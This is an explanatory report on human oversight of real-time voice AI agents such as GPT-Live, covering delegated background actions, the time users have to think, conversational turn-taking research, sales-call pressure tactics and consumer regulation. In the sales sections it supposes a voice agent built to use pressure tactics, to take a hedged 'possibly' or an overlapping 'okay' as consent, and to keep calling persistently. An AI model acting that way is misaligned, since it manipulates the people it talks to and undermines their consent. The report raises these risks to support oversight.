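# Human oversight of real-time voice AI: time to think, spoken consent and safeguards

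## What is a real-time voice agent, and who oversees it?

A real-time voice agent is an AI system that talks with people at about the pace of human conversation and can take actions such as making a payment or a booking. Companies use these agents to answer customer-service lines and take restaurant reservations, and many people talk to one in a phone app. Human oversight means that a person can follow what the agent is doing, judge whether it is right, and stop or reverse it if it is not.

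Speech may make this kind of oversight harder. Spoken words are gone once said, people expect an answer within a fraction of a second, and the newest agents keep working in the background during the conversation. The concern is greatest for consequential requests, which, if accepted by mistake, would cost money, disclose private information, harm someone or be hard to undo. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that once speech, memory, reasoning and outside software share one running system, spoken input can change things in the world. Accurate recognition and a fluent reply are no longer enough to show that the system understood the request, had authority to act on it, or produced the result the speaker wanted.

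### From a chain of models to continuous listening

Developers have built voice systems in three main ways, and ChatGPT has used each in turn (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, a chain of three models. A speech-to-text model transcribed what the user said, a large language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. Each model had to wait for the one before it, so the delays added up, and the transcript lost the speaker's tone and pacing. But as Xu and colleagues observe, the text passed between the stages makes it easier to find where an error occurred, provided somebody can see that text.

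ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a single model that took in audio and produced audio. It answered faster and kept more of the information that a transcript loses, but it still worked in turns. A separate, much smaller model, the turn detector, used silence to estimate when the user had finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026), both engineers at OpenAI, explain that the system cut the user off if the detector guessed too soon, and the reply felt sluggish if it guessed too late. The main model could not start until the detector had guessed. The detector could mistake a background cough, or a user's pause to think, for the end of a turn.

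GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, does not use that detector in its audio path. It is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call a tool (outside software, such as a search engine or a booking system).

GPT-Live also has a second, more capable model for requests that need search, longer reasoning or several steps. The voice model delegates these requests and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. At launch the second model was GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI opened the system to outside developers, who can pair the voice model with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times),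 gives the everyday example of a customer who phones about an order and an agent that looks up the shipment while it goes on chatting.

The system keeps the two kinds of work separate. Uberti told InfoQ, in *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026), that only the audio handling and the voice model run on the live path, while delegation, tools and record-keeping run behind it. A slow tool can therefore delay its own result without making the voice stall. But the voice model cannot fill a wait of any length, so the engineers also worked to shorten the delegated task as a whole. They load the conversation into the larger model before it receives a request, and they adjusted its reasoning effort and output limits to get useful results sooner. The pressure for quick replies therefore affects the larger model as well as the voice model, although ChatGPT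 users on paid plans can choose a setting that allows more reasoning.

OpenAI has steadily expanded what the system can do. By August, ChatGPT Voice could control a user's computer and coordinate other AI agents from the desktop app. The September release added phone calls. The current version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and developers on 19 November. Liberty Times reports that it handles letters and numbers better, which helps with tasks involving account numbers.

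More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI. That total includes people who only dictate text, so fewer hold conversations. Uberti and Malkani refer to "sub-second responsiveness", but OpenAI did not disclose latency measurements at launch, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For Moshi, a full-duplex model released by the French laboratory Kyutai in 2024, Xu and colleagues give a theoretical latency of about 160 milliseconds, and a real network would add to that. Even with that delay, systems of this kind respond on the same time scale as the short silences between human speakers.

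Other companies besides OpenAI also build real-time voice agents. Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an openly available model based on Moshi, in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab pairs a fast conversational model with a background reasoner, much as GPT-Live does. Google's Gemini Live offers continuous conversation with camera and screen sharing, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni combines streaming speech with built-in web search and function calls. Xu and colleagues caution that a developer's description of what Qwen3.5-Omni can do is not independent evidence that its actions were carried out and checked, a caution that applies widely to other systems.

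### The deliberation window

Oversight depends on how much time people have to think, and the speed of the agent's reply is only one influence on that. The deliberation window is the time between hearing a request or proposal and the moment an answer is expected or the action takes effect. An answer may be expected well before the action takes effect. Suppose an agent finishes describing a payment, the customer says yes half a second later, and the bank releases the money ten seconds after that. The customer had half a second to judge the proposal, and anyone who then noticed a mistake had up to ten seconds to stop the payment.

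People can take longer to decide than the pace of a conversation suggests. A short turn gap, the silence between one speaker's turn and the next, means a person must start answering quickly, but they can say "hang on" and then think for a minute before deciding. Full-duplex systems may even make this easier. OpenAI says GPT-Live stays quiet when a user needs a moment. Speak, a language-teaching software company, found in early evaluations that the model gave learners more time to think and interrupted them almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems had. This is a customer's result, published by the seller, and it concerns people searching for a word in a foreign language. It shows that a faster system need not rush its users, but it doesn't indicate how people behave when the agent has just asked them to agree to something.

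Waiting is also cheap. GPT-Live's voice layer costs developers five cents a minute, and since November they have been able to set a standby mode that lowers the price to two cents a minute after 5 to 60 seconds of silence. If a customer spent five minutes looking for a letter, the wait would cost the company 10 to 13 cents, excluding phone charges and the background model. The price of silence therefore gives operators little reason to hurry a caller, though they may have other commercial reasons to do so.

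The time available to catch an action depends on what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the point at which a provisional reading of someone's speech becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable action. They distinguish between deciding whether the person seems to have stopped speaking and deciding whether the system has enough evidence to act on its current understanding. If a developer lets the end of speech trigger the action, a correction made a second later may come too late.

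Delegation complicates this further because the agent's speech and actions now run separately. OpenAI's developer guide states that "Interrupting the spoken conversation leaves backend work running." A customer who says "wait, no" can stop the voice while the payment proceeds. Telling the voice model to drop the subject does not cancel the payment either. The company that builds the application has to connect the conversation to the backend work, and the guide makes it responsible for permissions, confirmations and the state of each task. If a caller changes an appointment from Friday to Thursday, the application must update the task and discard any result from the Friday request. It should let the agent report an action as done only after the tool has confirmed success. Even then, an action can be complete before the user hears about it and learns that the time to object has passed.

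Developers can therefore choose how long this second form of the window lasts. They could hold every payment for an hour without making the conversation less fluent, because the agent would keep talking in the meantime.

### Three situations and the people who could step in

How much either form of the window matters depends on who started the conversation and who wants what from it.

A user may instruct an agent to pay a bill or move a meeting. The user has usually decided before speaking, and the more likely problem is that the agent gets the instruction wrong or acts before the user has finished revising it, so the time available to notice and stop the action matters most.

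The problem is different when an agent asks the user to agree to something. A support agent might offer store credit instead of a refund, or a longer contract at a lower price. The customer may be hearing the terms for the first time, and an operator with its own interests wrote the agent's instructions. Even a perfectly executed action can be bad for the customer, so the main constraint is the customer's time to judge the offer.

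An agent may also phone a person who did not ask for the call. OpenAI's list of partner integrations includes Twilio, for incoming and outgoing calls, and Telnyx, for outgoing calls. The person who picks up has no invoice in front of them, has not been thinking about the subject and cannot easily tell who is calling. They may have no account with the caller, and so no app where they can check the request. At the listed price, the voice layer costs the caller three dollars per hour of talk, so it is cheap to make many such calls.

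The first overseer in all of these cases is the person on the line, who knows what they want but hears only what the agent says aloud. The operator's staff can see more. OpenAI's documentation describes how a company's server can connect to a running session, follow the transcript and the delegated tasks, and send commands, and OpenAI's Presence product for businesses can escalate a case to a human. An automated monitor can use the same server connection to check the conversation as it happens and interrupt it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live's own checks. But both staff and software may be reading text that is still changing. Uberti and Malkani explain that the wording of the newest message in a GPT-Live transcript, and even the speaker it is attributed to, may change as more speech arrives.

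Regulators oversee calls indirectly, by setting the conditions under which the others work. In the European Union, the central provision is Article 14 of the AI Act. The wording reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14* requires that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. Under the text given by activeMind.legal, they must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article concerns people whom an organisation has assigned to oversight, who in a call centre are more naturally the operator's staff than the caller. Its stop provision is also hard to apply to delegated work, because a command that silences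 the voice but leaves a payment running would not halt the system.

Many voice agents will fall outside the article because it covers only high-risk systems, including AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that assesses loan applicants by phone would probably qualify, but one that only carries out a customer's transfer does not clearly fit any of these categories. The article is also not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July, and the National Law Review reports that the rules for these stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. High-risk AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices has until August 2028. The Act's transparency obligations, however, have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law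 firm Steptoe. They include a duty to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, which is of some help to people who answer unexpected calls.

### One transfer, on a screen and by voice

For example, a bank could let a customer send €2,400 to a builder through an ordinary web form or through a voice agent with access to the account. The table covers a plain version of each, with no extra safeguards.

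| Chance to… | On a screen | By voice |
|---|---|---|
| Reread | The name, account number and amount stay visible until the customer presses a button | The customer hears them once and must ask to hear them again |
| Compare | The customer can hold the invoice beside the screen and check digit by digit | The customer must keep the digits in mind, or find the invoice while the agent waits |
| Stop before approving | Doing nothing is enough; the form can sit there for an hour | The customer has to say something, because silence invites another prompt |
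| Stop after approving | A cancel button, if the bank provides one, acts on the payment itself | "Stop" reaches the voice first, and cancels the payment only if the bank has linked the two |

A customer can ask a voice agent what a fee is for and get an immediate answer, and someone who is blind or has their hands full may find a form harder to use than a voice agent. A bank can also combine voice with a screen. ChatGPT already shows visual cards for topics such as weather and stocks while the user is talking, and a banking app could show the payee and the amount in the same way. However, a customer on an ordinary phone call may not have a screen within reach, and OpenAI plans a portable speaker without one, with devices available in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DeepLearning.AI.

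Developers already test agents on this kind of work. OpenAI evaluated GPT-Live on 97 spoken banking-support tasks in which the agent could use account tools, and measured the fraction it completed successfully. This score is a fair measure of whether the agent can do the job, but it doesn't show whether a customer listening to the builder's account number would have noticed a wrong digit in time.

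## How much time does conversation leave for thinking?

People in conversation usually start to answer about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. Preparing even one word takes about three times as long, so they must start preparing their answer while they are still listening. Nearly all the evidence concerns conversation between people. It comes from conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, and from psycholinguists, who run experiments on how people understand and produce language.

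### The rules for taking turns

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published the standard account of turn-taking in 1974. They began by observing that nobody decides in advance the order of speakers, the length of turns or what people will say, yet most of the time only one person talks and the next starts almost at once.

Their model has two parts, as Cosper and Pika (2025) explain in *Human turn-taking development*. The first describes what a turn is made of. It can be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word, and wherever such a unit could be complete, another person may come in. The second part describes who speaks next. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, give its rules in order:

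1. If the current speaker has chosen the next one, for instance by asking them a question, the current speaker must stop and the chosen person should start.
2. If the current speaker has chosen nobody, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

The rules apply again at every point where a turn could end. On a two-person call, a question always selects the other person to speak next, so both people know who is expected to break any silence that follows.

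These rules set no time limit, but in a group the second one gives people a reason to hurry. *Competition Reduces Response Times in Multiparty Conversation* (Holler, Alday and colleagues, 2021) compares recordings of the same speakers in pairs and in threes, and reports shorter gaps in the threes, except after questions. On a call between two people, nobody else is competing for the turn, so the pressure to answer quickly must have another source. Much of it seems to come from what people infer from a delay.

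### How long the gaps are

Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed answers to yes/no questions in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages. Cosper and Pika put the sample at 95 to 247 questions per language. The mean gap before an answer was 208 milliseconds (ms), according to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and averages for individual languages ranged from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. In every language, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed. Stivers and colleagues counted a nod or an audible breath as the start of an answer, so the first word often came a little after the measured gap ended.

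Levinson and Torreira collected measurements from several sets of recordings and added their own analysis of 348 American phone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. The most common gaps lasted 100 to 200 ms. Speakers overlapped in 30% of speaker changes, but only briefly, and both people were talking at once for less than 4% of the time. In the earlier recordings they review, 70 to 82% of speaker changes happened within half a second. They also note that people take turns faster on the phone than face to face.

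*From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022), a larger study, found an even shorter average gap of 59 ms across 674,223 changes of speaker in two-person stretches of informal talk in 24 languages. Overlaps counted as negative gaps, and 46% of turns began slightly before the previous one had ended, which pulls the mean towards zero. The study also timed every kind of turn, even a passing "mhm". The mix of turns cannot fully explain the short average, though, because Cosper and Pika report that it did not change radically when Dingemanse and Liesenfeld looked only at questions and answers in ten languages. The two studies' averages differ by about 150 ms, but in both the listener has well under half a second on average.

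The closest match to an unexpected phone call is a set of 10,950 calls between American strangers, each pair talking about an assigned topic. Cavalcanti and Skantze (2025), in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, found a mean gap of 300 ms between turns. Gaps were slightly longer on sensitive topics such as perjury and drug testing than on films or hobbies. The pairing mattered far more than the topic. It accounted for about 41% of the variation, compared with about 13% for the individual speaker, so the same person may answer slowly with one partner and quickly with another.

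If people adjust to a voice agent in the same way, an agent that always replies at once could lead its users to reply faster. The agent's speed would then affect how long users have to think, even if it never interrupts them. This is a guess, because Cavalcanti and Skantze studied only human pairs.

Some communities leave longer gaps. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average of 750 ms between question and answer in conversations in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. That figure is based on only 62 cases, but it is well above the longest average in the ten-language study. A system tuned to American callers might treat an ordinary Garrwa gap as a failure to answer.

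### Planning a reply while listening

Psycholinguists usually measure preparation time by asking people to name a picture. Levinson and Torreira break down the typical 600 ms as follows: 175 ms to recognise the thing and settle on a concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to arrange them into syllables, and 145 to prepare the movements of speech. Longer answers take longer to start, with people needing 740 to 800 ms to begin naming two objects and about 1,500 ms to begin a simple sentence describing a scene.

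A person who answers 200 ms after a question ends, using a word that took 600 ms to prepare, must have started preparing it at least 400 ms before the question ended. For the simple sentence, the head start would have to be 1,300 ms. The average uninterrupted stretch of speech in the American phone calls lasted only 1,680 ms, so the listener would have to start planning before a quarter of it had passed.

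Speech is full of brief silences, and a listener needs about 200 ms to recognise that the speaker has really stopped. Choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 ms. Someone who prepared an answer and then waited for silence would therefore start after about 550 ms, later than most people do. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners work out early what kind of response the speaker wants, prepare it, and hold it until they hear signs that the turn is about to end, such as a drawn-out last syllable.

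Experiments confirm that people start planning their answers early. In a quiz that Meyer (2023) describes in *Timing in Conversation*, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson asked for the name of a film character and put the decisive clue, "also called 007", either in the middle of the question or at the end. Participants answered after about 640 ms when the clue came in the middle and 950 ms when it came at the end. Within half a second of the clue, brain recordings showed a pattern that the researchers linked to planning. The pattern was much weaker when participants only had to remember the questions.

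Planning during someone else's turn is inefficient, though. Bögels and Levinson (2023) point out in *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* that the early clue gave participants about 1,700 ms of extra time but saved them only 300 ms. In their own version of the quiz, they used ultrasound to watch participants' tongues and found no sign, for at least two seconds after the early clue, that participants were readying their tongues any sooner.

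People do not always start planning a reply as early as they can. *Working Together* (Meyer, Alday and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Sjerps and Meyer in which participants heard a speaker describe one row of objects and then had to describe another row themselves. They could have begun planning after the first noun, but they turned to their own objects only about a second before the speaker finished. Waiting may have spared them the effort of holding a long reply in mind.

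Some researchers think the puzzle is smaller than it looks, because many quick turns require almost no planning. A backchannel, such as "mhm" or "yeah", signals that the speaker can go on, without adding new content. Knudsen, Creemers and Meyer (2020), in *Forgotten Little Words*, found that backchannels made up 19% of all contributions in a set of Dutch conversations and 16% in a German one. Other contributions opened with a filler like "eh" or with a word for yes or no, which gives the speaker time to plan the rest. In many more, a speaker was continuing after the other person's "mhm".

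But when Knudsen and colleagues excluded all of these, the remaining contributions were still fast, beginning on average 81 ms before the previous speaker had finished in Dutch and 143 ms before in German. Many opened with small grammatical words such as "and", which may be quicker to prepare than the name of an object. Bögels and Levinson add that in carefully checked samples of questions and answers, which contain no backchannels, most replies still came after around 200 ms. These samples are the relevant ones for oversight because an agent requests approval by asking a question.

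Meyer notes that speakers often plan only the first word or two and work out the rest as they go, which is why everyday speech has so many hesitations and restarts. A person can therefore meet the expectation of a prompt answer by saying "well…" after 200 ms, before they have decided anything.

### Quick agreement and slow refusal

Some answers come faster than others. Conversation analysts call a response "preferred" if it goes along with what the previous speaker was trying to do, and "dispreferred" if it doesn't, whatever the person responding privately wants. For example, accepting an invitation is the preferred response even for someone who doesn't want to go.

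Kendrick and Torreira studied how people responded to invitations, offers and requests in English phone calls. According to Levinson and Torreira's summary, once the gap before a response passed 300 ms, unqualified acceptances became less likely, and both acceptances and refusals were more likely to be hedged, as in "yes, but…". Gaps of 700 ms or more tended to come before refusals and other dispreferred responses. *Breathing for answering* (Torreira, Bögels and Levinson, 2015) reports that dispreferred responses also more often followed an audible breath.

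Part of this delay may come from breathing in rather than from tact. Torreira and colleagues recorded the breathing of Dutch friends as they talked, and analysed 171 questions and answers. When the person answering breathed in first, the answer most often came after 576 ms, against 100 ms when they did not. People were more likely to breathe in before longer answers, but whether the answer was a preferred one made no measurable difference. Refusals usually include a reason, which makes them longer than "sure", so some are probably late because the speaker breathes in first.

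The experiment by Meyer and colleagues removes both politeness and length as factors. Twenty Dutch speakers looked at four coloured objects and answered questions, such as whether they had a green sweater, with just "yes" or "no". When the objects had different colours, "yes" took 344 ms on average and "no" 417 ms. When all four had the same colour, which made the answer easier to predict, "no" was slightly faster, at 200 ms against 234. Saying "no" is therefore not slow in itself, and refusals in conversation are more likely slowed by the explaining and softening that go with them.

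Because refusals tend to come late, listeners can treat a delay as a sign of refusal. In one of Levinson and Torreira's examples, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." They also cite experiments in which gaps of 600 ms or longer led listeners to infer an unwelcome answer. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld cite a 2011 comparison by Roberts and colleagues, which showed that people across cultures find a gap meaningful once it exceeds a few hundred milliseconds, though the exact threshold varies between cultures.

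This is awkward for someone who only wants to think, since for the first second or so their silence sounds the same as reluctance. A sympathetic listener may respond by withdrawing the request or making it easier to decline, as the caller did about Monday. The delay then protects a person who was going to refuse. But a caller who wants a yes can take the same silence as a cue to push harder.

### Asking what the other person meant

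People do take longer to respond when they have trouble hearing or understanding. In *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, Kendrick (2015) studied more than nine hours of video of English-speaking friends and relatives. He found 222 requests for clarification, such as "what?", "who?" or "what'd you mean?", about one every two and a half minutes. He compared the timing of 169 of them with that of 169 answers to yes/no questions from the same recordings. The median gap was 721 ms before a request for clarification and 339 ms before an answer.

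People used the additional time in several ways. Some were still trying to work out what they had heard, and occasionally understood it just after asking, like the woman who said "Huh?" and then, a moment later, "Yeah." Others looked at the speaker and waited, which gave the speaker a chance to rephrase without being asked. Some raised their eyebrows, and the speaker sometimes clarified before they had to ask. An agent on an ordinary phone line cannot see these looks and expressions, so a caller has to put the problem into words.

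The extra 400 ms or so is a small gain. Asking a clarifying question gains much more time, because the original request stays open for several seconds while the other person answers. People ask such questions all the time, so a customer who says "sorry, which account?" can get more time to think without seeming to resist.

Outright corrections came sooner, after a median gap of 274 ms, though Kendrick had only 12 cases. Someone who already knows the right name or number can apparently object about as fast as they can agree. For a voice agent's user, the difficulty is spotting the error.

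### Does the pace favour a hasty yes?

Fast conversation may make people agree too easily, although this is only an inference. People have to start answering within a few hundred milliseconds, which is enough time for a plain acceptance, but a pause to think may sound like reluctance. An undecided person might say yes to avoid the awkwardness.

The timing studies support each of these premises but do not establish the conclusion. People who have already decided to accept can answer at once because they have no refusal to soften, so the link between speed and acceptance could arise even if speed never changed anyone's mind. A fast answer shows that planning began early, which is often harmless. In Meyer's example, a café customer already has an order ready when the barista begins "What can…". Likewise, a user who has just told an agent to move a meeting to Thursday can approve the change quickly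 because they thought about it before giving the instruction.

To show that pace causes bad agreements, researchers would have to vary how long people have to answer the same request and compare what they accept. Time-pressure experiments come closer to doing this.

Better evidence supports a narrower concern, that people listen less carefully once they have started to plan a reply. Bögels and Levinson describe a study that used questions with a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). Participants noticed fewer of these errors when they could already plan an answer. In a separate study of brain activity, unpredictable words in the rest of a question produced a weaker reaction after planning had begun, but only in participants who generally answered fast. Those participants may have been prioritizing their reply over listening.

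This matters because the person is supposed to be checking what the agent says. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I send the €2,400 to the builder, using the new account number from this morning's email?" The customer expects to pay the builder and can have a "yes" ready by the middle of the sentence. The changed account number, which should worry them, comes while they are preparing to speak. If the agent gave the account details first and then asked for approval, the customer would have less to listen to while planning a reply. Nobody in these studies was approving a payment, and people may listen more carefully when their own money is involved, so the size of the effect on real requests is unknown.

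Even then, the customer can say "hang on" or ask a question, though how well that works depends on how the other party responds.

### Talking to a machine

*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) examines how people handle this with machines. It draws on video of 100 encounters between museum visitors and Pepper, a small humanoid robot, recorded in France in 2022. It also uses 11 recordings from 2025 of people at home talking to ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while they played cards or read the newspaper. The robot followed scripted rules, but both systems relied on silence as the sign that the user had finished speaking.

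Such a system treats any speech it detects as a turn that needs a response. It will answer an "uh huh" that meant "go on", or a remark to somebody else in the room. Rudaz and colleagues call this the omnirelevance of speech, and they show people adapting how they communicate because of it. Some used gestures the machine could not detect to communicate with each other without triggering a response. One woman who had never used a voice agent talked to it at first as she would to a person, but gradually stopped doing so.

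A human listener may hear a pause as reluctance, but a silence-based agent treats it as the end of a turn and starts speaking. The usual ways of gaining time also fail, because the agent can treat "Hmm, let me see" or half a sentence as a finished turn if a pause follows. Rudaz and colleagues cite earlier work on voice assistants for people with dementia, in which short pauses in the middle of a sentence often triggered a response. A customer who turns to her husband to ask whether the amount sounds right may hear the agent's opinion before his. Asking for a second opinion is a simple and effective check on a consequential request, and the agent's design makes it harder to get one.

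The study is a close reading of selected moments, so it shows that people adapt in these ways but not how often, and it does not measure how long they wait before answering a machine. It also does not establish whether people mind seeming reluctant to a machine. If they do not, a user could keep a voice agent waiting longer than they would a human caller, and one source of pressure to answer quickly would disappear.

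The technology has also changed since those recordings. In 2025, Rudaz and colleagues described full-duplex systems as almost absent from commercial products. GPT-Live can stay quiet while the user thinks, which removes the most obvious cause of the behaviour they saw, but the model still has to determine whether "is that right?" was meant for the agent or for the husband.

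## What do pressured sales conversations show?

Recordings of sales calls show how one speaker can reduce the other's chances to refuse. Salespeople gain from a quick yes, whereas most people in the timing studies had little to gain from one.

### Asking when before asking whether

*Putting persuasion (back) in its interactional context* (Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2020) analyses 150 cold calls, which are sales calls to people who did not ask for them. The calls date from December 2015 and January 2016, and three British office-equipment companies supplied them. Nine salespeople phoned staff at schools and private firms to try to arrange face-to-face sales meetings.

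In a typical call, the seller first gets agreement to meet and then proposes a time. One seller reminds a Mr Gupta that they have discussed his old phone system and asks, "Can we come and have a chat". She immediately adds that the visit might help him, and when he still doesn't answer, she suggests this month or next. He agrees after 0.3 seconds, and they move on to the third week of January. Suggesting dates makes refusing a little harder, because a simple "no" would now sound like a no to the dates, and he would have to say more to turn down the meeting itself.

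Mr Gupta at least heard a question and had a moment to answer it. In another call, the seller says he "just really wanted to tee up a time" for an expert to visit. This is a statement, so it does not call for an answer. The seller then takes an audible breath, which shows that he has more to say, and asks whether the prospect (the trade's word for a possible customer) has a date in mind. The prospect says "Okay" while the seller is already talking and soon suggests next Tuesday, although the seller never asked him whether he wanted the meeting.

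Two other sellers got the same result in different ways. One said that the prospect's colleague Eva had advised her to schedule a meeting, and asked if December or January would suit. Another wanted to "reschedule" a meeting from the previous year, which implied that the prospect had once accepted it, though Huma and colleagues could not tell whether he had. Both prospects answered by discussing dates.

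Refusals usually start later than acceptances. This helps the seller, who can keep talking and be asking about March before a reluctant person has begun to object. *Persuasive conduct* (Huma, Stokoe and Sikveland, 2018), an earlier study of 153 calls, describes two milder methods. Sellers give reasons that the prospect goes along with before learning what they lead to, and they make the meeting sound like a small thing.

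These studies explain how the methods work, but they do not measure how much the methods raise the chance that a prospect agrees. Some of these prospects might also have agreed if asked directly. The stakes were low, since a person who regrets accepting a meeting can cancel it. Still, the methods are specific enough to teach. Salespeople who took training based on this research told the researchers that they had doubled their appointment rates.

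A company could write the same methods into a voice agent's instructions. It could also forbid them by requiring the agent to ask whether the customer wants something, and to get a clear answer, before asking when they want it or how many. A supervisor could fairly easily check a transcript to see whether the agent followed this sequence.

### How people resist

*The interactional organisation of initial business-to-business sales calls with prospective clients* (Huma, 2018) cites a success rate of about 3% for cold calls. The thesis describes how prospective clients resist by blocking (trying to end the sale) or stalling (slowing it down). *Resistance in business-to-business “cold” sales calls* (Huma and Stokoe, 2023) also reports both kinds of resistance from 159 calls.

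People who block often respond to the seller's plan instead of the question. When a seller asks a head teacher whom to email about photocopiers, he says there would be no purpose because the school has a long contract. She points out that the contract will expire one day and that he will then want prices. He replies that he doesn't need a reminder, and thanks her. In another call, a receptionist declines to give a manager's name because there is "no point really". Neither the head teacher nor the receptionist needs to argue about the product's quality.

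Stalling is less reliable. One prospect says he would be happy to talk, but only after April. The seller immediately accepts the delay and offers to book a meeting, so the prospect gains time but loses the chance to decide later whether to meet at all. A school administrator does better by answering "Possibly" and saying that she has plenty of time. Her seller never proposes a date, and the call ends without an appointment. Huma repeatedly finds that sellers treat a hedged answer as too weak a basis for going ahead.

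That protection depends on the listener understanding that "possibly" is not a yes. A voice agent might treat it as one, and might also take an "okay" said while the agent is still talking as consent. Human sellers also have a reason to give up, because an hour of hopeless calls costs an hour's wages. An AI caller costs so little to run that it can be much more persistent.

### Offers that end with the call

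Sellers can also openly shorten the time customers have to think, by saying that a price is good only until they hang up. The economists Armstrong and Zhou showed in 2016 why this can be profitable even when buyers calculate perfectly. *Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) summarises their models, in which buyers visit sellers one at a time and cannot look elsewhere while a time-limited offer is open. Anyone who turns the offer down gives up a known price for an unknown one. Some buyers therefore stop searching, sellers face less competition, and prices rise or people end up with products that suit them less well. The deadline has to be short and separate for each customer, as it is on a phone call but not in a department store's sale.

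Sugden and colleagues tested whether human psychology makes such offers even more tempting. Participants had ten points to spend on an imaginary good and kept whatever they did not spend. At the end, the computer picked a few of their choices and paid £1 for every 2.5 points earned. In each of 30 rounds, six cards turned over one by one on a screen, each showing a price. One price, always among the first three shown, was between 0 and 4 points. The other five could be anywhere from 0 to 10. In half the rounds, the low-priced offer was time-limited and vanished when the next card turned over, after either 4 or 12 seconds. All other offers stayed open until the end of the round.

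In one example round from the study, the time-limited card offers a price of 1.75 points, the best lasting offer so far is 2.27, and three cards remain. A person who declines the time-limited offer will pay about 1.61 on average, slightly less than 1.75. But about 56% of the time, none of the remaining cards will beat 1.75, and the person will pay more. A cautious buyer therefore takes the certain price, even though it is slightly higher than the average result of waiting.

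Participants were cautious in this way, more so than when they faced equivalent choices presented as lotteries. The researchers had also expected people to accept more offers when they had less time, but they accepted fewer. According to the University of East Anglia, where Sugden and Wang worked, extending the limit from 4 to 12 seconds raised the probability of acceptance by 13 per cent. This surprised the researchers, so they ran a second experiment on time limits. They also tested for an effect of regret by showing some participants the cards they would have seen had they continued, and found none.

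Sugden concluded that sellers gain from time-limited offers mainly because buyers cannot compare them with other offers, rather than because time pressure makes buyers' decisions less rational. Wang, in *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers*, adds that psychological factors strengthen the effect, particularly when buyers are not very short of time.

Other experiments have had mixed results on how attractive time-limited offers are. Sugden and colleagues report that Huck and Wallace found people searching too little when the first shop's offer was time-limited, though many seem to have misunderstood that the shop's price could later fall. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang found people rejecting time-limited offers that they should have taken. They suggest that a hurried buyer's first instinct is to avoid the offer.

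This evidence counts against the simple idea that hurrying people makes them agree. But the card game treated silence differently from a phone call. Participants who did nothing for four seconds were counted as refusing, even if they were just too slow to decide. On a call, silence brings another prompt, and the customer has to speak to refuse. Sugden and colleagues note that conversational norms add pressure in telephone selling, which they did not study, and that 12 seconds, ample for comparing two numbers, might feel extremely short to someone weighing a real offer on the phone.

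### Cancelling afterwards

If the main harm is that buyers cannot compare offers during the call, a right to cancel could repair much of it, because they can check other prices afterwards. Whether buyers have that right depends on where they live.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales. It covers purchases of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary places such as a hotel room or fairground. It does not cover sales made entirely by phone or online, so an American who accepts a voice agent's offer has no general federal right to cancel, although some states have their own rules.

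The Telemarketing Sales Rule does cover phone sales, but its protections apply before payment. Sellers must state the total cost and any important restrictions, and get the customer's express, informed consent to charge a particular account. If the customer doesn't pay by credit or debit card, the seller also needs proof of authorisation, such as a signed form or a recording in which the customer approves stated amounts and dates. If a free trial turns into a paid subscription and the seller already holds the account details, the customer must also give at least the last four digits of the account number, and the seller must record the whole call.

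Reciting four digits takes slightly longer than saying yes and makes clear that money is involved. Otherwise, these duties provide evidence that the customer agreed, but not that they had time to think. The rule also exempts many calls that customers make themselves and most calls between businesses, so its consent duties would not have applied to calls like those Huma and colleagues studied.

Separate US rules govern whether an AI may phone someone at all. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law on automated calls. A company therefore needs a person's prior consent to call them with such a voice, and the commission's rules require written consent for marketing calls. The Supreme Court weakened the commission's position in June 2025 by holding in *McLaughlin Chiropractic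 v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the law. The consent requirement also does not apply when a customer phones a company and reaches its voice agent, because the company did not place the call.

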